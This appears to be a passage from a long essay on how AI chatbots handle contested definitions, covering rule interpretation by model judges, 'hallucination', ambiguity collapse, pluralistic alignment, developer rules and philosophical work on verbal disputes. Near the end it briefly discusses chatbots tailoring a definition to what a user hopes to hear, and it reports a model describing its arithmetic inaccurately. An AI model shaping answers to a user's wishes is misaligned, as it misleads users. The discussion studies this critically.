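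Gur-Arieh and colleagues later cited the 85% as disagreement about what counts as humanity's benefit, but it is weaker evidence of that than it sounds. A case counts if even one judge dissents, so a single outlier model could produce a high figure even if the other four always agreed. Many requests to chatbots also have little to do with humanity. Two judges could agree on what benefits humanity and still differ over whether a soup recipe "indicates a desire" for that benefit. Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies to the case at hand, as He and colleagues themselves point out. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The study does show that models can apply the same sentence inconsistently, which is a problem for anyone relying on it.

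The team tried two remedies. One was to tell the judges how to read a rule, using twelve strategies based on how American courts read laws, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. The team tested this with 5,000 cases on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Judges given no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules, but only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

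The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged cases under each wording twelve times, once with each strategy. The team measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the twelve readings that reach verdict y. D is 0 if all twelve agree, about 0.41 if one differs from the other eleven, and 1 if they split six to six. The table gives averages over the 5,000 cases for three of the five rewritten rules.

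| Original: "Your response must …" | D | Rewritten: "Your response must …" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation and similar rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

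Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change of meaning in these versions. However, the first rewrite seems to change the meaning, and the disagreement fell because the duty became weaker. The soup recipe obeys the new rule because it does not promote torture, but it arguably breaks the old one because it does nothing to oppose torture. The last rewrite still leaves "harm" undefined, and its low score shows only that one model gave nearly the same verdicts under twelve sets of instructions. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

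Gur-Arieh and colleagues' deeper objection is that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity. They think the result might have been worse if all five judges had agreed, because it would have looked as though only one reading was correct. They are right that agreement among models does not settle a question of values. But a model applying the rule still has to reach a verdict, so the practical question is who chooses the reading. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes keeping the general principles and adding a set of human decisions on example cases, drawn from varied contexts and cultures. The model would still apply a single reading, chosen by people.

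### Lopsided disputes and the three versions of the view

A list of definitions can mislead when nearly everyone prefers one of them. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 said the word should not cover answers in which a model expresses uncertainty. If a user asks whether a chatbot that says "I don't know" is hallucinating, "no" summarizes those researchers' opinion better than two definitions side by side, which would be false balance.

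"Give one definition" can mean at least three things. The model might give the definition most people use, or the one accepted by specialists in the relevant field. Or it might adopt a working definition for a single answer, saying that it is doing so and where the definition comes from.

The word "hallucination" shows how these can differ. Suppose someone asks a chatbot who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and it says it isn't sure but it may have been Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse. Kim and colleagues also examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Researchers have used the word for factual mistakes, departures from a source, bad reasoning and uncertain answers, often without defining it. A model that follows this loose majority usage would call the guess about Murakami a hallucination, but a model that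 follows what 23 of the 24 researchers said would not. Yet only four of the 24 said that their own work had made the distinction, so even among specialists the majority depends on whether one counts opinions or publications.

Kim and colleagues stipulate that a hallucination is an incorrect answer given without any expression of uncertainty. They call it a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly when asked the question again in any of about ten other wordings, and a "confabulation" if it never does. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, instead stipulate that an output is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false in a specified reference world, under a specified rule for what to do when sources conflict. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, answers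 that he is fictional and has no real address. This is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but not if the real world is.

Liu and colleagues hope to unify the older definitions, and in a sense they succeed, since most of those definitions amount to different choices of reference world. But two researchers can accept the formula, choose different worlds and still disagree about Holmes. The formula works better as a template for writing working definitions than as a single definition.

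The majority definition is fine for someone who wants to know how people ordinarily use a word. It is less suitable for technical work, where common usage may be the source of the confusion. The experts' definition works well when a field has a body that can decide, as astronomy did for "planet", but badly for "consciousness", because the experts come from several fields and don't agree.

### Who chooses, and whether anyone can tell

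The main objection to all three versions is that somebody has to choose the definition, and the reader may not notice the choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imagine a manager who asks a model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could mean productive, good at leading or good for the team. The model picks a standard without mentioning it and names a candidate, and the manager thinks he has received an objective assessment. They call this "normative smuggling". Technical terms carry a similar risk. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that words such as "alignment" and "hallucination" have both a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one. If a model uses the technical meaning without saying so, readers may therefore assume the everyday one.

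This objection is very strong against an unlabelled definition, whether it comes from the majority or from experts, but much weaker against one with a label and a source. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a distinction from social scientists, who have long measured contested concepts such as democracy. The "background concept" is everything people mean by a word, and the "systematized concept" is the explicit definition that one study adopts. Writing down the systematized concept makes it easier to challenge, because researchers who don't write it down still make the same choices, but in scoring rules and software, where outsiders have trouble finding them.

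Labelling a definition need not take long. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that at least eight definitions of model collapse are in use and names the two it uses. A chatbot helping the programmer could likewise say that it will count only wrong answers given without any sign of doubt, as Kim and colleagues propose, and that many papers also count hedged ones. The programmer could then start work at once or ask for the other count.

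Labelling the chosen definition does not make it a good choice. If a model's answer states that "qualified" will mean years of experience, the manager can see the standard, but he also needs a reason for it and some idea of the alternatives. A labelled definition can also still be vague, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out about written scoring guides. Someone using such a guide still has to decide whether a mildly doubtful phrase counts as expressing uncertainty.

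The labelled working definition withstands the objection best of the three versions. The other two are defensible when the model states whose usage it is reporting and that usage is dominant. But a working definition only suits people who need one in order to do something else. A student who asks what "consciousness" means so that she can follow the argument about it wants to know what other people mean by the word, and a working definition tells her only how the chatbot will use it.

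## The view that a model should set out the competing definitions

A model can help a student follow the debate about consciousness by describing the main senses of the word, who uses each, and where they conflict. If the model gives only one definition, such as wakefulness, the student might read Thomas Nagel on bats and think he is asking whether they are awake, even if the model labels the definition carefully.

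People who favour setting out the competing definitions think this helps other users as well as students, because working out what a disputed word should mean is often part of the user's own task. A parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child has to decide what the child needs protecting from, and a model that picks a definition without saying so makes that decision for the parent.

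### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion in which people normally propose, contest and justify meanings. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones, but not a word with one clearly correct sense in context, such as "bank" in a sentence about a mortgage.

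People and institutions also settle on meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from them in three ways. Models are cheap and always available, so one model's habits affect an enormous number of answers. Readers tend to treat a model's polished prose as the final answer, whereas another person's opinion is more likely to start a conversation. And institutions usually settle meanings through a known procedure in which identifiable people give reasons and others can appeal.

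The point about scale is the strongest. The comparison with other people is rightly qualified with a "perhaps", since many patients take a doctor's word as final. An American insurance case illustrates the point about procedure. The dispute was over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It replied that the work "can be considered part of landscaping", though other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare definitions, weigh the consequences of each and publish reasons that later courts can reject. Newsom described his experiment in a published opinion, so lawyers could criticise it, but most people who ask a chatbot what a word means leave no such record.

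The possible harms fall into three levels. At the level of process, people lose the chance to think a question through, to learn by doing so, and to help decide what a word means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Before one ranking came to dominate American law schools, applicants read about each school's mission, visited, and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Once the ranking dominated, they could look up the "best" school without asking what "best" meant to them. The paper's chatbot example is weaker. A tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy, an online teaching organisation, said that the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, which readers interpret in many ways, "represents my yearning for the past". The "my" suggests that the chatbot was speaking as Gatsby, who would be expected to give only his own interpretation.

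An answer that gives only one definition is less informative. Someone who asks what privacy is might learn that it is control over personal information, but not that others define it as freedom from surveillance. Such an answer can also obscure borderline cases. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a new law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". The Bible has passages that at least allude to such acts, and a plain yes or no on whether it depicts them would hide how debatable the case is.

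Many small choices about definitions add up and change how everyone uses a word. Social scientists, for example, have models label posts as "toxic", and later researchers treat those labels as the truth, so one model's definition of toxicity becomes the standard. If every model uses the same definition, other meanings gradually drop out of use. If models use different definitions, one person may learn that equality means applying the same rules to everyone and another that it means equal opportunity, and they will then misunderstand each other.

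Setting out the competing definitions can also break up a coalition, which is one of the harms on this list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the slogan "We are the 99%" united people angry about debt, housing, wages and political influence because it gave little detail, and that fixing its meaning can break up such a coalition. A model that listed four meanings of the slogan would divide these people at least as effectively as one that chose a single meaning. The same applies to the alliance that Critch thinks the word "consciousness" holds together.

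Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual, and most of their examples show that ambiguity collapse could lead to harm, not how often it does. Training tends to favour a single confident answer, so they suggest that developers also reward a model for noticing that a question has several readings, and for listing them or asking which one the user means. They also suggest that a company that moderates posts could have a model judge each one under several paraphrases of the same policy, and pass it to a person when the verdicts differ. Here the disagreement identifies the cases that need a human decision, whereas He and colleagues treated it as a fault to remove.

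Chat interfaces could also let users switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". This is sensible, but it helps only people who suspect that there are alternatives. Someone who assumes that "intelligence" has one correct meaning would have no reason to use the switch, so the default setting matters a great deal.

This view does not require a model to list the competing definitions every time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues grant that models must often choose a meaning, and they hold that the choice is a concern only if it leads to one of the harms they describe. Telling a nurse which box to tick probably leads to none of them.

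### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A larger body of research covers what a model should do when people disagree about politics or morals. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three aims that later researchers have adopted. Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, which a single response can do by combining them. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking up a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving different answers across repeated samples, in the same proportions as some population holds them.

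An Overton-pluralistic model asked "What is consciousness?" would describe wakefulness, awareness, self-awareness and subjective experience in one reply. If the user asked for the word as a coma specialist uses it, a steerable model would explain that usage. Suppose 60% of a population use "consciousness" to mean awareness, 30% wakefulness and 10% subjective experience. If a thousand people asked a distributionally pluralistic model the question, about 600 would read that consciousness is awareness, 300 that it is wakefulness and 100 that it is subjective experience.

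Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, write the distributional aim as a formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the group whose views set the standard. P_M is the probability that the model gives that answer, and P_H is the share of people in the group who would give it. The choice of group matters because a model can match a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. In a made-up example, Wu and Bodhwani take two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still chooses A half the time overall, so it matches the combined population exactly. If the groups were nurses and philosophers, and the options were wakefulness and subjective experience, the model would give most nurses the philosophers'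 definition and most philosophers the nurses' definition.

Of the three kinds of pluralism, only Overton pluralism gives the student what she needs. Even if the model matches the right group, distributional pluralism does little for someone who asks once, because that person sees one definition and cannot tell that other users will see different ones. It suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. Steerable pluralism helps people who already know which sense to ask for.

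Models may present several perspectives without being designed to do so. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the suggestion that ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer chatbot answers typically include a few perspectives. Researchers have also built systems specifically for this purpose. In 2024, Shangbin Feng and colleagues combined a general model with several that specialised in particular communities, and used another model to summarise the results. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained one small model to give pluralistic answers by itself.

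All this work concerns opinions more than meanings, and the difference affects how a model should write its answer. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three aims by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The possible answers are to expand them broadly, to expand them with exemptions, and to keep current access, and nobody can consistently hold all three. But a neurologist can use "conscious" to mean "awake" in one conversation and "having experiences" in another without contradicting herself. A model that lists definitions therefore has to tell readers whether anyone disagrees, which they could see for themselves from a list of opinions.

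### Coverage and validity

A list can look pluralistic merely because it is long. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair two measures:

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

O_H is the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and O_M is the set of views in the model's answer. The overlap, O_M ∩ O_H, is the set of views in both. Vertical bars mean the number of views in a set. Coverage is the share of supported views that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of views in the answer that anyone supports.

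Suppose people support five definitions of intelligence: achieving goals in many environments, learning skills efficiently, the general factor behind test scores, adapting to one's surroundings, and making things that other people value. A model lists the first three and a definition nobody supports, knowing a lot of trivia. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. If it added the two missing definitions and nine more unsupported ones, its coverage would rise to 5/5 but its validity would fall to 5/15.

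Someone has to decide when two wordings express the same definition, and the scores depend on that decision. For example, an answer that gives introspection as a meaning of "consciousness" but leaves out awareness of awareness has missed a meaning if the two are separate, as Critch counted them, but not if they are the same. The count also affects how much emphasis each view gets. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every view gets equal weight, splitting one view in two increases its influence although nobody has changed their mind.

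Someone also has to draw up the set of supported views. Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to record who proposed each view, who judged it defensible, and where the judges disagreed. Even a diverse panel may work from a narrow list, because its members cannot endorse a definition that nobody showed them.

Neither measure accounts for who holds a view. Wu and Bodhwani found 38 cases in which a paper tested one of the three kinds of pluralism against the views of a defined population. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those looked separately at countries or social groups. This gap matters for definitions because the most useful thing to know about a sense is often who uses it. For example, a student who learns that doctors usually use "conscious" to mean "awake" can guess what the word means in a hospital report.

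### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle contested questions, but they seem to have written them mainly for questions of opinion. OpenAI introduced the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (Lin, 2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity is still a strong default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing their preference. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new Spec.

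The Spec's guidance on ambiguous questions is more relevant to definitions. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should cover all the readings of such a question if possible, and seek clarification as needed. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It is unclear whether the guidance on ambiguity applies to "What is consciousness?", because the request is clear and only the word's definition is in dispute. Disputed definitions are difficult cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

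The older rules and tests support the same approach. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec had a rule about presenting perspectives "from any point of an opinion spectrum", as Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of objectivity with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It scores answers for five kinds of political bias, such as expressing personal opinions or covering one side more fully than the other. Some people define "racism" as individual prejudice and others as a system of unequal treatment. Choosing between these definitions comes close to taking a political side, so the test could catch a one-sided answer, but it would not catch a one-sided definition of a nonpolitical term such as "hallucination".

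*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and plays a large part in its training. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. The document also explains that it uses "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever those words normally mean. This avoids imposing a definition, but it leaves Claude to work out the normal meaning of words whose meaning people have disputed for centuries.

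OpenAI's test of political bias, in which one model grades another's answers, has a similar problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the grading instructions rely on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which political traditions understand differently. The grading model therefore has to settle on one meaning of "legitimate" to check whether the other model's answers are fair to several views.

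### Objections, and how far due weight answers them

Taken literally, Overton pluralism would make many answers far too long, because Sorensen and colleagues ask for all the reasonable answers, and model collapse alone has eight published definitions. Wikipedia's rule of due weight handles this well. If five definitions account for 40%, 30%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the usage in reliable sources, an answer that gives the three most common covers only 3/5 of the definitions but 90% of the usage, and it can briefly mention that others exist. Readers sometimes need one of the rare definitions, though, so Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether a model leaves out uncommon views that people do support.

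A reader given four definitions may also be no closer to acting. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would reply that hesitation can be useful. They cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who points to evidence that removing some road markings and signs can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers who are less sure of the rules pay more attention to one another. But unlike a driver, who still has to get through the junction, a reader can close the chat or take whichever definition came first.

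Giving definitions weight in proportion to their popularity does not reduce paralysis, because a definition's popularity does not show what follows from it. The model can reduce paralysis by explaining what follows from each definition. If someone asks whether a patient who has opened her eyes is conscious, the model can address two senses of the word by answering that she is awake, but that only further tests could show whether she is aware.

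Another fault of a bare list is that it presents all its definitions as equals. Due weight corrects this when one side of a dispute has far more support, but in other cases it is hard to know what to weigh. Counting researchers' opinions and counting their papers gave different majorities for "hallucination", and counting ordinary speakers' opinions might give another. Proportion is also only one defensible aim. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish estimating how common each view is from giving every view equal visibility, and accept that a tool for deliberation may bring forward neglected views. They ask only that its designers say which they are doing. A chatbot could do this by labelling its list "most common first" or "in no particular order".

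The hardest objection to answer is that somebody has to decide which definitions are reasonable enough to include. Listing several definitions does not remove the developer's influence, because training still affects which ones the model includes. A reader may even trust a list more than a single definition if she assumes the list is complete.

Due weight is a better standard than "reasonable" because outsiders can check whether a definition has support in reliable sources. But it favours people who publish, and a definition that is common among patients or in another language may have few sources that an English-speaking editor would find. Someone must also decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors argue about that on talk pages that anyone can read, whereas a model leaves no comparable record of why it included one definition and omitted another. If the model named a source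 for each definition, readers could at least see whose usage it relied on.

A list of competing definitions will serve some readers badly even if it gives each definition the right weight. Wikipedia's editors have to choose one balance for everybody because they cannot know who will open the article. A chatbot often has some idea who is asking. A nurse, for example, may well have mentioned that she is filling in a patient's chart.

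## The view that the definition should depend on the purpose of the question

On the third view, the right definition depends on what the person will do with the word, so the nurse should get the one definition of "conscious" that her chart uses, and the student should get several.

The philosophers behind this view were writing about arguments between people. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers recommends that instead of asking "What is X?", people decide what they want X to do and then look for something that can do it. He expects most philosophical words to have several useful concepts related to them, each suited to a different purpose, and thinks it matters little which one gets the name.

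### Barring the disputed word

The botanist and the cook could end their argument about the tomato by explaining what each meant by "fruit". Most words are harder to split so neatly, because people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that does not begin with definitions:

1. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they settled the new sentence either way, reasonable people would also settle the old one.
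3. If they find such a sentence, they have a real disagreement and can argue about that. If they don't, the dispute was probably verbal.

If two people disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer, they can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else.

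Chalmers handles questions of the form "What is X?" by replacing X with a numbered term for each proposed definition. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they agree about how valuable each is and how much moral responsibility goes with it, their dispute was only about the word. If one of them thinks that nobody is responsible for anything without freedom₂ and the other disagrees, their dispute is substantive. Chalmers argues that any remaining disagreement about which one is *really* freedom is only about how the word is used, which a linguist could investigate.

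Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. A disagreement about whether free will is compatible with determinism may be verbal for one pair of philosophers and real for another.

The test also has an exception. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. If they stop using the word "conscious", they can only restate the dispute in near-synonyms, for example by asking whether the mouse has experiences. Chalmers thinks it would be hasty to call this dispute verbal, because they may have run out of more basic words. He calls it a bedrock dispute, and thinks disputes about what people morally ought to do may be another example.

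Anyone who runs out of arguments could claim to have reached bedrock. Chalmers says that this claim is rarely plausible (nobody has a bedrock dispute about whether something is a car), but he admits that he has no foolproof way to tell when it is true. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot, since "consciousness" is one of the words it most needs help with.

### Arguments about how to use a word

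Chalmers thinks most verbal disputes are pointless once people agree on the facts, though he makes exceptions for law, contracts and politics. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) think people often have good reason to argue about a word. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but if everyone in the kitchen calls it spicy, Callie will have to stop adding chili powder.

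Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each cook says something true by their own standard of spiciness, and by using the word that way also recommends that standard to the other. Their recommendations conflict, though their literal statements don't. The same thing can happen with words that have a more fixed meaning. Callers to a sports radio programme once argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They all knew how fast he was, but probably disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

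The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once counted pain as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. Two people who each use a different one of these definitions could agree exactly on what waterboarding does to a prisoner and still disagree about whether it is torture. Pointing out that their definitions differ would not end the argument, because whether an act counts as torture affects whether governments may do it.

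Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, distinguish metalinguistic negotiations from disputes about what a word already means, which evidence about usage can settle. They also accept that one person can judge the same word by different standards in different places. She might want categories that match real divisions in nature when she is in a laboratory, and practical ones at home. If people are arguing only to pass the time, perhaps neither proposal is better.

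Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that arguing about how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine disagreement about values. This seems right, since two people can disagree about whether to waterboard a prisoner without using the word "torture", and they can argue about whether Missouri is in the Midwest with little at stake. Plunkett and Sundell partly allow for this, since they say people usually start arguing about a word because they disagree about something else. A chatbot that answers only the question about the word may therefore miss what the user cares about.

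### Asking what a word should mean

Some philosophers practice conceptual engineering, which means trying to improve words instead of describing them. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) distinguishes three ways to take a question such as "What is knowledge?" We can take it as a question about what our concept of knowledge is, about what in the world we refer to when we talk about knowledge, or about what purpose the concept has and which concept would best serve that purpose.

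Haslanger takes the third approach to gender and race because she wants definitions that will be "effective tools in the fight against injustice". She defines gender by social position, so women are people whom a society subordinates, with sexual difference as the marker. Someone could be a woman in this sense without having a female body. Haslanger does not claim that this is the only acceptable definition, and her approach allows others for different concerns. For instance, a doctor deciding whom to invite for cervical screening needs a definition based on anatomy.

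The usual objection is that a revised definition answers a different question from the one people asked. The philosopher Herman Cappelen calls this Strawson's Challenge, after Peter Strawson, and describes it as the worry that such proposals "simply change the topic" (quoted in McPherson and Plunkett 2024). Haslanger replies that ordinary concepts are vague enough to allow some revision. She thinks a revised definition may keep the old word if it still helps explain the main things people used the word for, and if the political effects of taking over the word are acceptable.

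Cappelen also thinks that a word's meaning can change without changing the topic, but he doubts that anyone can control such changes. A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day may have more control over them than any philosopher. This is a reason for the chatbot to report a revised definition along with its purpose rather than adopt it for everyone.

Researchers have started to use language models to revise definitions. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), one model looks for a realistic case that a definition gets wrong, a model then repairs the definition, and the two steps repeat. The experiments cover 20 concepts and use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The successive definitions of each concept drew on 12 to 16 separate criteria. For lying, these included believing that the statement is false and intending to deceive.

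Whether something is a counterexample to a definition can depend on the definition's purpose. Suppose a witness misleads a court with a statement that is literally true. A parent explaining lying to a child might want the definition of lying to include this, while a court deciding whether the witness committed perjury might not. Repeated revision will not produce one definition that suits both, so someone has to tell language models what the definition is for.

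### "Is this language model conscious?"

Suppose Ana says that a chatbot is conscious and Ben says that it isn't. They can apply Chalmers's test by asking narrower questions that don't use the words "conscious", "aware" or "sentient".

1. *Does it take in information and use it to reason and answer?* Yes. If a user mentions a sick dog, the chatbot can bring it up later when she asks for help planning a holiday.
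2. *Can it report accurately on what is happening inside it?* Sometimes. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as children learn at school, but it had actually estimated the rough total and worked out the last digit separately. In another experiment that year, they planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better.
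3. *Does it feel like anything to be the chatbot?* Nobody knows. What it says about its feelings is weak evidence, because it learned from text by people who have feelings, and post-training also affects how it describes itself.
4. *Should people avoid harming it for its own sake?* This depends partly on the third question and partly on values. Some people think that only a being that can suffer deserves such concern, while others would extend it to anything with goals of its own.

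Ana may have meant that the chatbot uses information, and Ben may have meant that it feels nothing. If Ana also thinks it feels nothing, and they agree about the other two questions, they disagreed only about what a word means.

Carla agrees with Ben about how the chatbot uses information and how well it reports on itself, but she thinks it does feel like something to be the chatbot. She and Ben can look for a more basic disagreement, such as whether the right computation is enough for feeling or whether it takes living tissue. But they still need the word "feeling" to state that disagreement, so on Chalmers's account they have probably reached bedrock. He also warns that someone who thinks flies are conscious and someone who thinks only humans are may be using the same concept, so a chatbot shouldn't conclude from Carla's different verdict that she is using the word loosely.

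The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that Ben and Carla have nothing left to disagree about. He held that once people have settled what a system can do, including what it can discriminate and report, any further question about consciousness is empty. Chalmers disagrees, so the test leaves a dispute about whether the third question is a real one.

*Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism* examines a related dispute between two groups who agree that everything is physical. Illusionists conclude that nobody is conscious because they think consciousness would require something non-physical. Their opponents think conscious states are physical and conclude that people are conscious. According to the paper, the two sides differ "only about how to make an indeterminate term precise". If that is correct, an illusionist who tells Ben that neither he nor the chatbot is conscious disagrees with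 him less than it seems.

Ben and Carla might also agree that nobody knows whether the chatbot feels anything, but disagree about whether to treat it kindly just in case. That is a disagreement about values and acceptable risks, and a definition won't settle it.

A chatbot could give most of this answer in a short paragraph. It would have to include the question about feeling, even though it cannot answer that question. Answering only the first two questions would change the topic to one with more evidence.

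### Asking, inferring and stating the sense

A chatbot can ask the user which sense they need, infer it from the conversation, or assume one and say so.

In 2020, Sewon Min and colleagues found that more than half of a standard set of questions people had typed into Google were ambiguous. Models have tended not to ask what people mean. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported that models did less than people to check for mutual understanding, and that training on people's preferences between answers made this worse.

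Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi suspected that this happens because raters judge a reply before they see where the conversation goes, when a clarifying question looks unhelpful. When the researchers scored replies by simulating the next turns, their models learned to ask more useful questions, and the answers scored 5% higher on a measure of how well they matched what different users wanted.

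These studies mostly concern questions that have a definite answer once it is clear what they mean, such as when a film came out in a particular country. Disputed definitions are harder, because a user who is asked which sense of "conscious" he means may reply "the normal one". He will find it easier to say what he is trying to do, so a chatbot should ask whether he is reading a medical report or thinking about animal welfare.

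Inferring the intended sense saves the user a step, but it requires enough context. Haket and Daniels, in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, studied 24 words, including "planet", "truth" and "family", in recordings of British conversations. They used BERT, an older language model, to represent each occurrence of a word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and then grouped similar occurrences. The groups were least distinct when BERT was given about nine tokens, roughly the length of an average remark, and most distinct with about 40 tokens on either side. These groups need not correspond to senses, and newer models use context much better, but no model can work out a user's purpose from "What is consciousness?" alone.

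Context can also bias a definition. Evgrafova, De Langhe and colleagues (2025), in *Stance-aware Definition Generation for Argumentative Texts*, trained small Llama models on dictionaries, then gave them sentences from debates about topics such as abortion and the death penalty and asked for a definition of the topic. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. About 39% of the definitions from a model trained on Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary, favored one side of the debate, and 77% of those favored the same side as the sentence. Prompting this model for the "contextual" definition made its definitions match the sentence's side slightly more often.

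A model trained only on standard dictionaries favored one side in 5.5% of its definitions, including "abortion is the act of deliberately killing a fetus". Larger models may do this less often. Still, a chatbot that infers the meaning of "abortion" from a user's angry message could present the user's opinion as a definition.

Stating the assumed sense is often the best compromise. Suppose a chatbot has a one in four chance of guessing the wrong sense, and a wrong guess that the user doesn't notice wastes five minutes. Guessing silently then wastes 75 seconds on average. A clarifying question might take every user 15 seconds to answer. A stated assumption might take three seconds to read and another 20 to correct when it is wrong, which averages eight seconds. But a chatbot should ask first when mistakes are hard to undo, such as when it is about to label ten thousand posts as "toxic".

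### Where purpose is a poor guide

When a definition varies with purpose, people can think they agree when they don't. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether a patient is conscious, and it answers that she is, in the sense that she is awake. The nurse leaves out that sense and tells the patient's son only that his mother is conscious, which he takes to mean that she can understand him. Chalmers points out that agreement can be merely verbal, just as disputes can. The best protection is to leave the disputed word out of the conclusion. "She is awake, but nobody has tested whether she understands speech" means much the same to the son as to the nurse.

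A chatbot may also choose the definition that a user would like. An official who wants to waterboard a prisoner, for example, would benefit from the Justice Department's old, narrow definition of torture, and some evidence suggests that models cover fewer views when given information about a user's beliefs. Haslanger asks whether a concept serves our *legitimate* purposes, so a defender of this view need not give people whatever definition helps them. One way to separate a purpose from a preferred conclusion is to test whether the chatbot would choose the same definition if the user hoped for the opposite answer. The definition used on the nurse's chart stays the same whatever she hopes to record. If the official would get the narrow definition when he wants to waterboard a prisoner and the United Nations' definition when he wants to prosecute someone else for waterboarding, the chatbot is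 following his wishes. Developers can check for this by changing only the hoped-for answer in a prompt, though they will miss some cases because users don't always reveal what they hope for.

Some disputes will remain even if a chatbot carefully separates the senses of a word. A court applying a law against torture can't avoid the word, because it is in the law. A lawyer can ask which definition applies in her country. But a voter who asks whether waterboarding is torture may want to know what the law should forbid, and he can't learn that from two definitions. The chatbot can explain what interrogators could do under each definition, to show him what the argument is about. He and his opponents would still have to argue with each other about which definition their country should use.

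## How disputes on Wikipedia end, and what they leave in the articles

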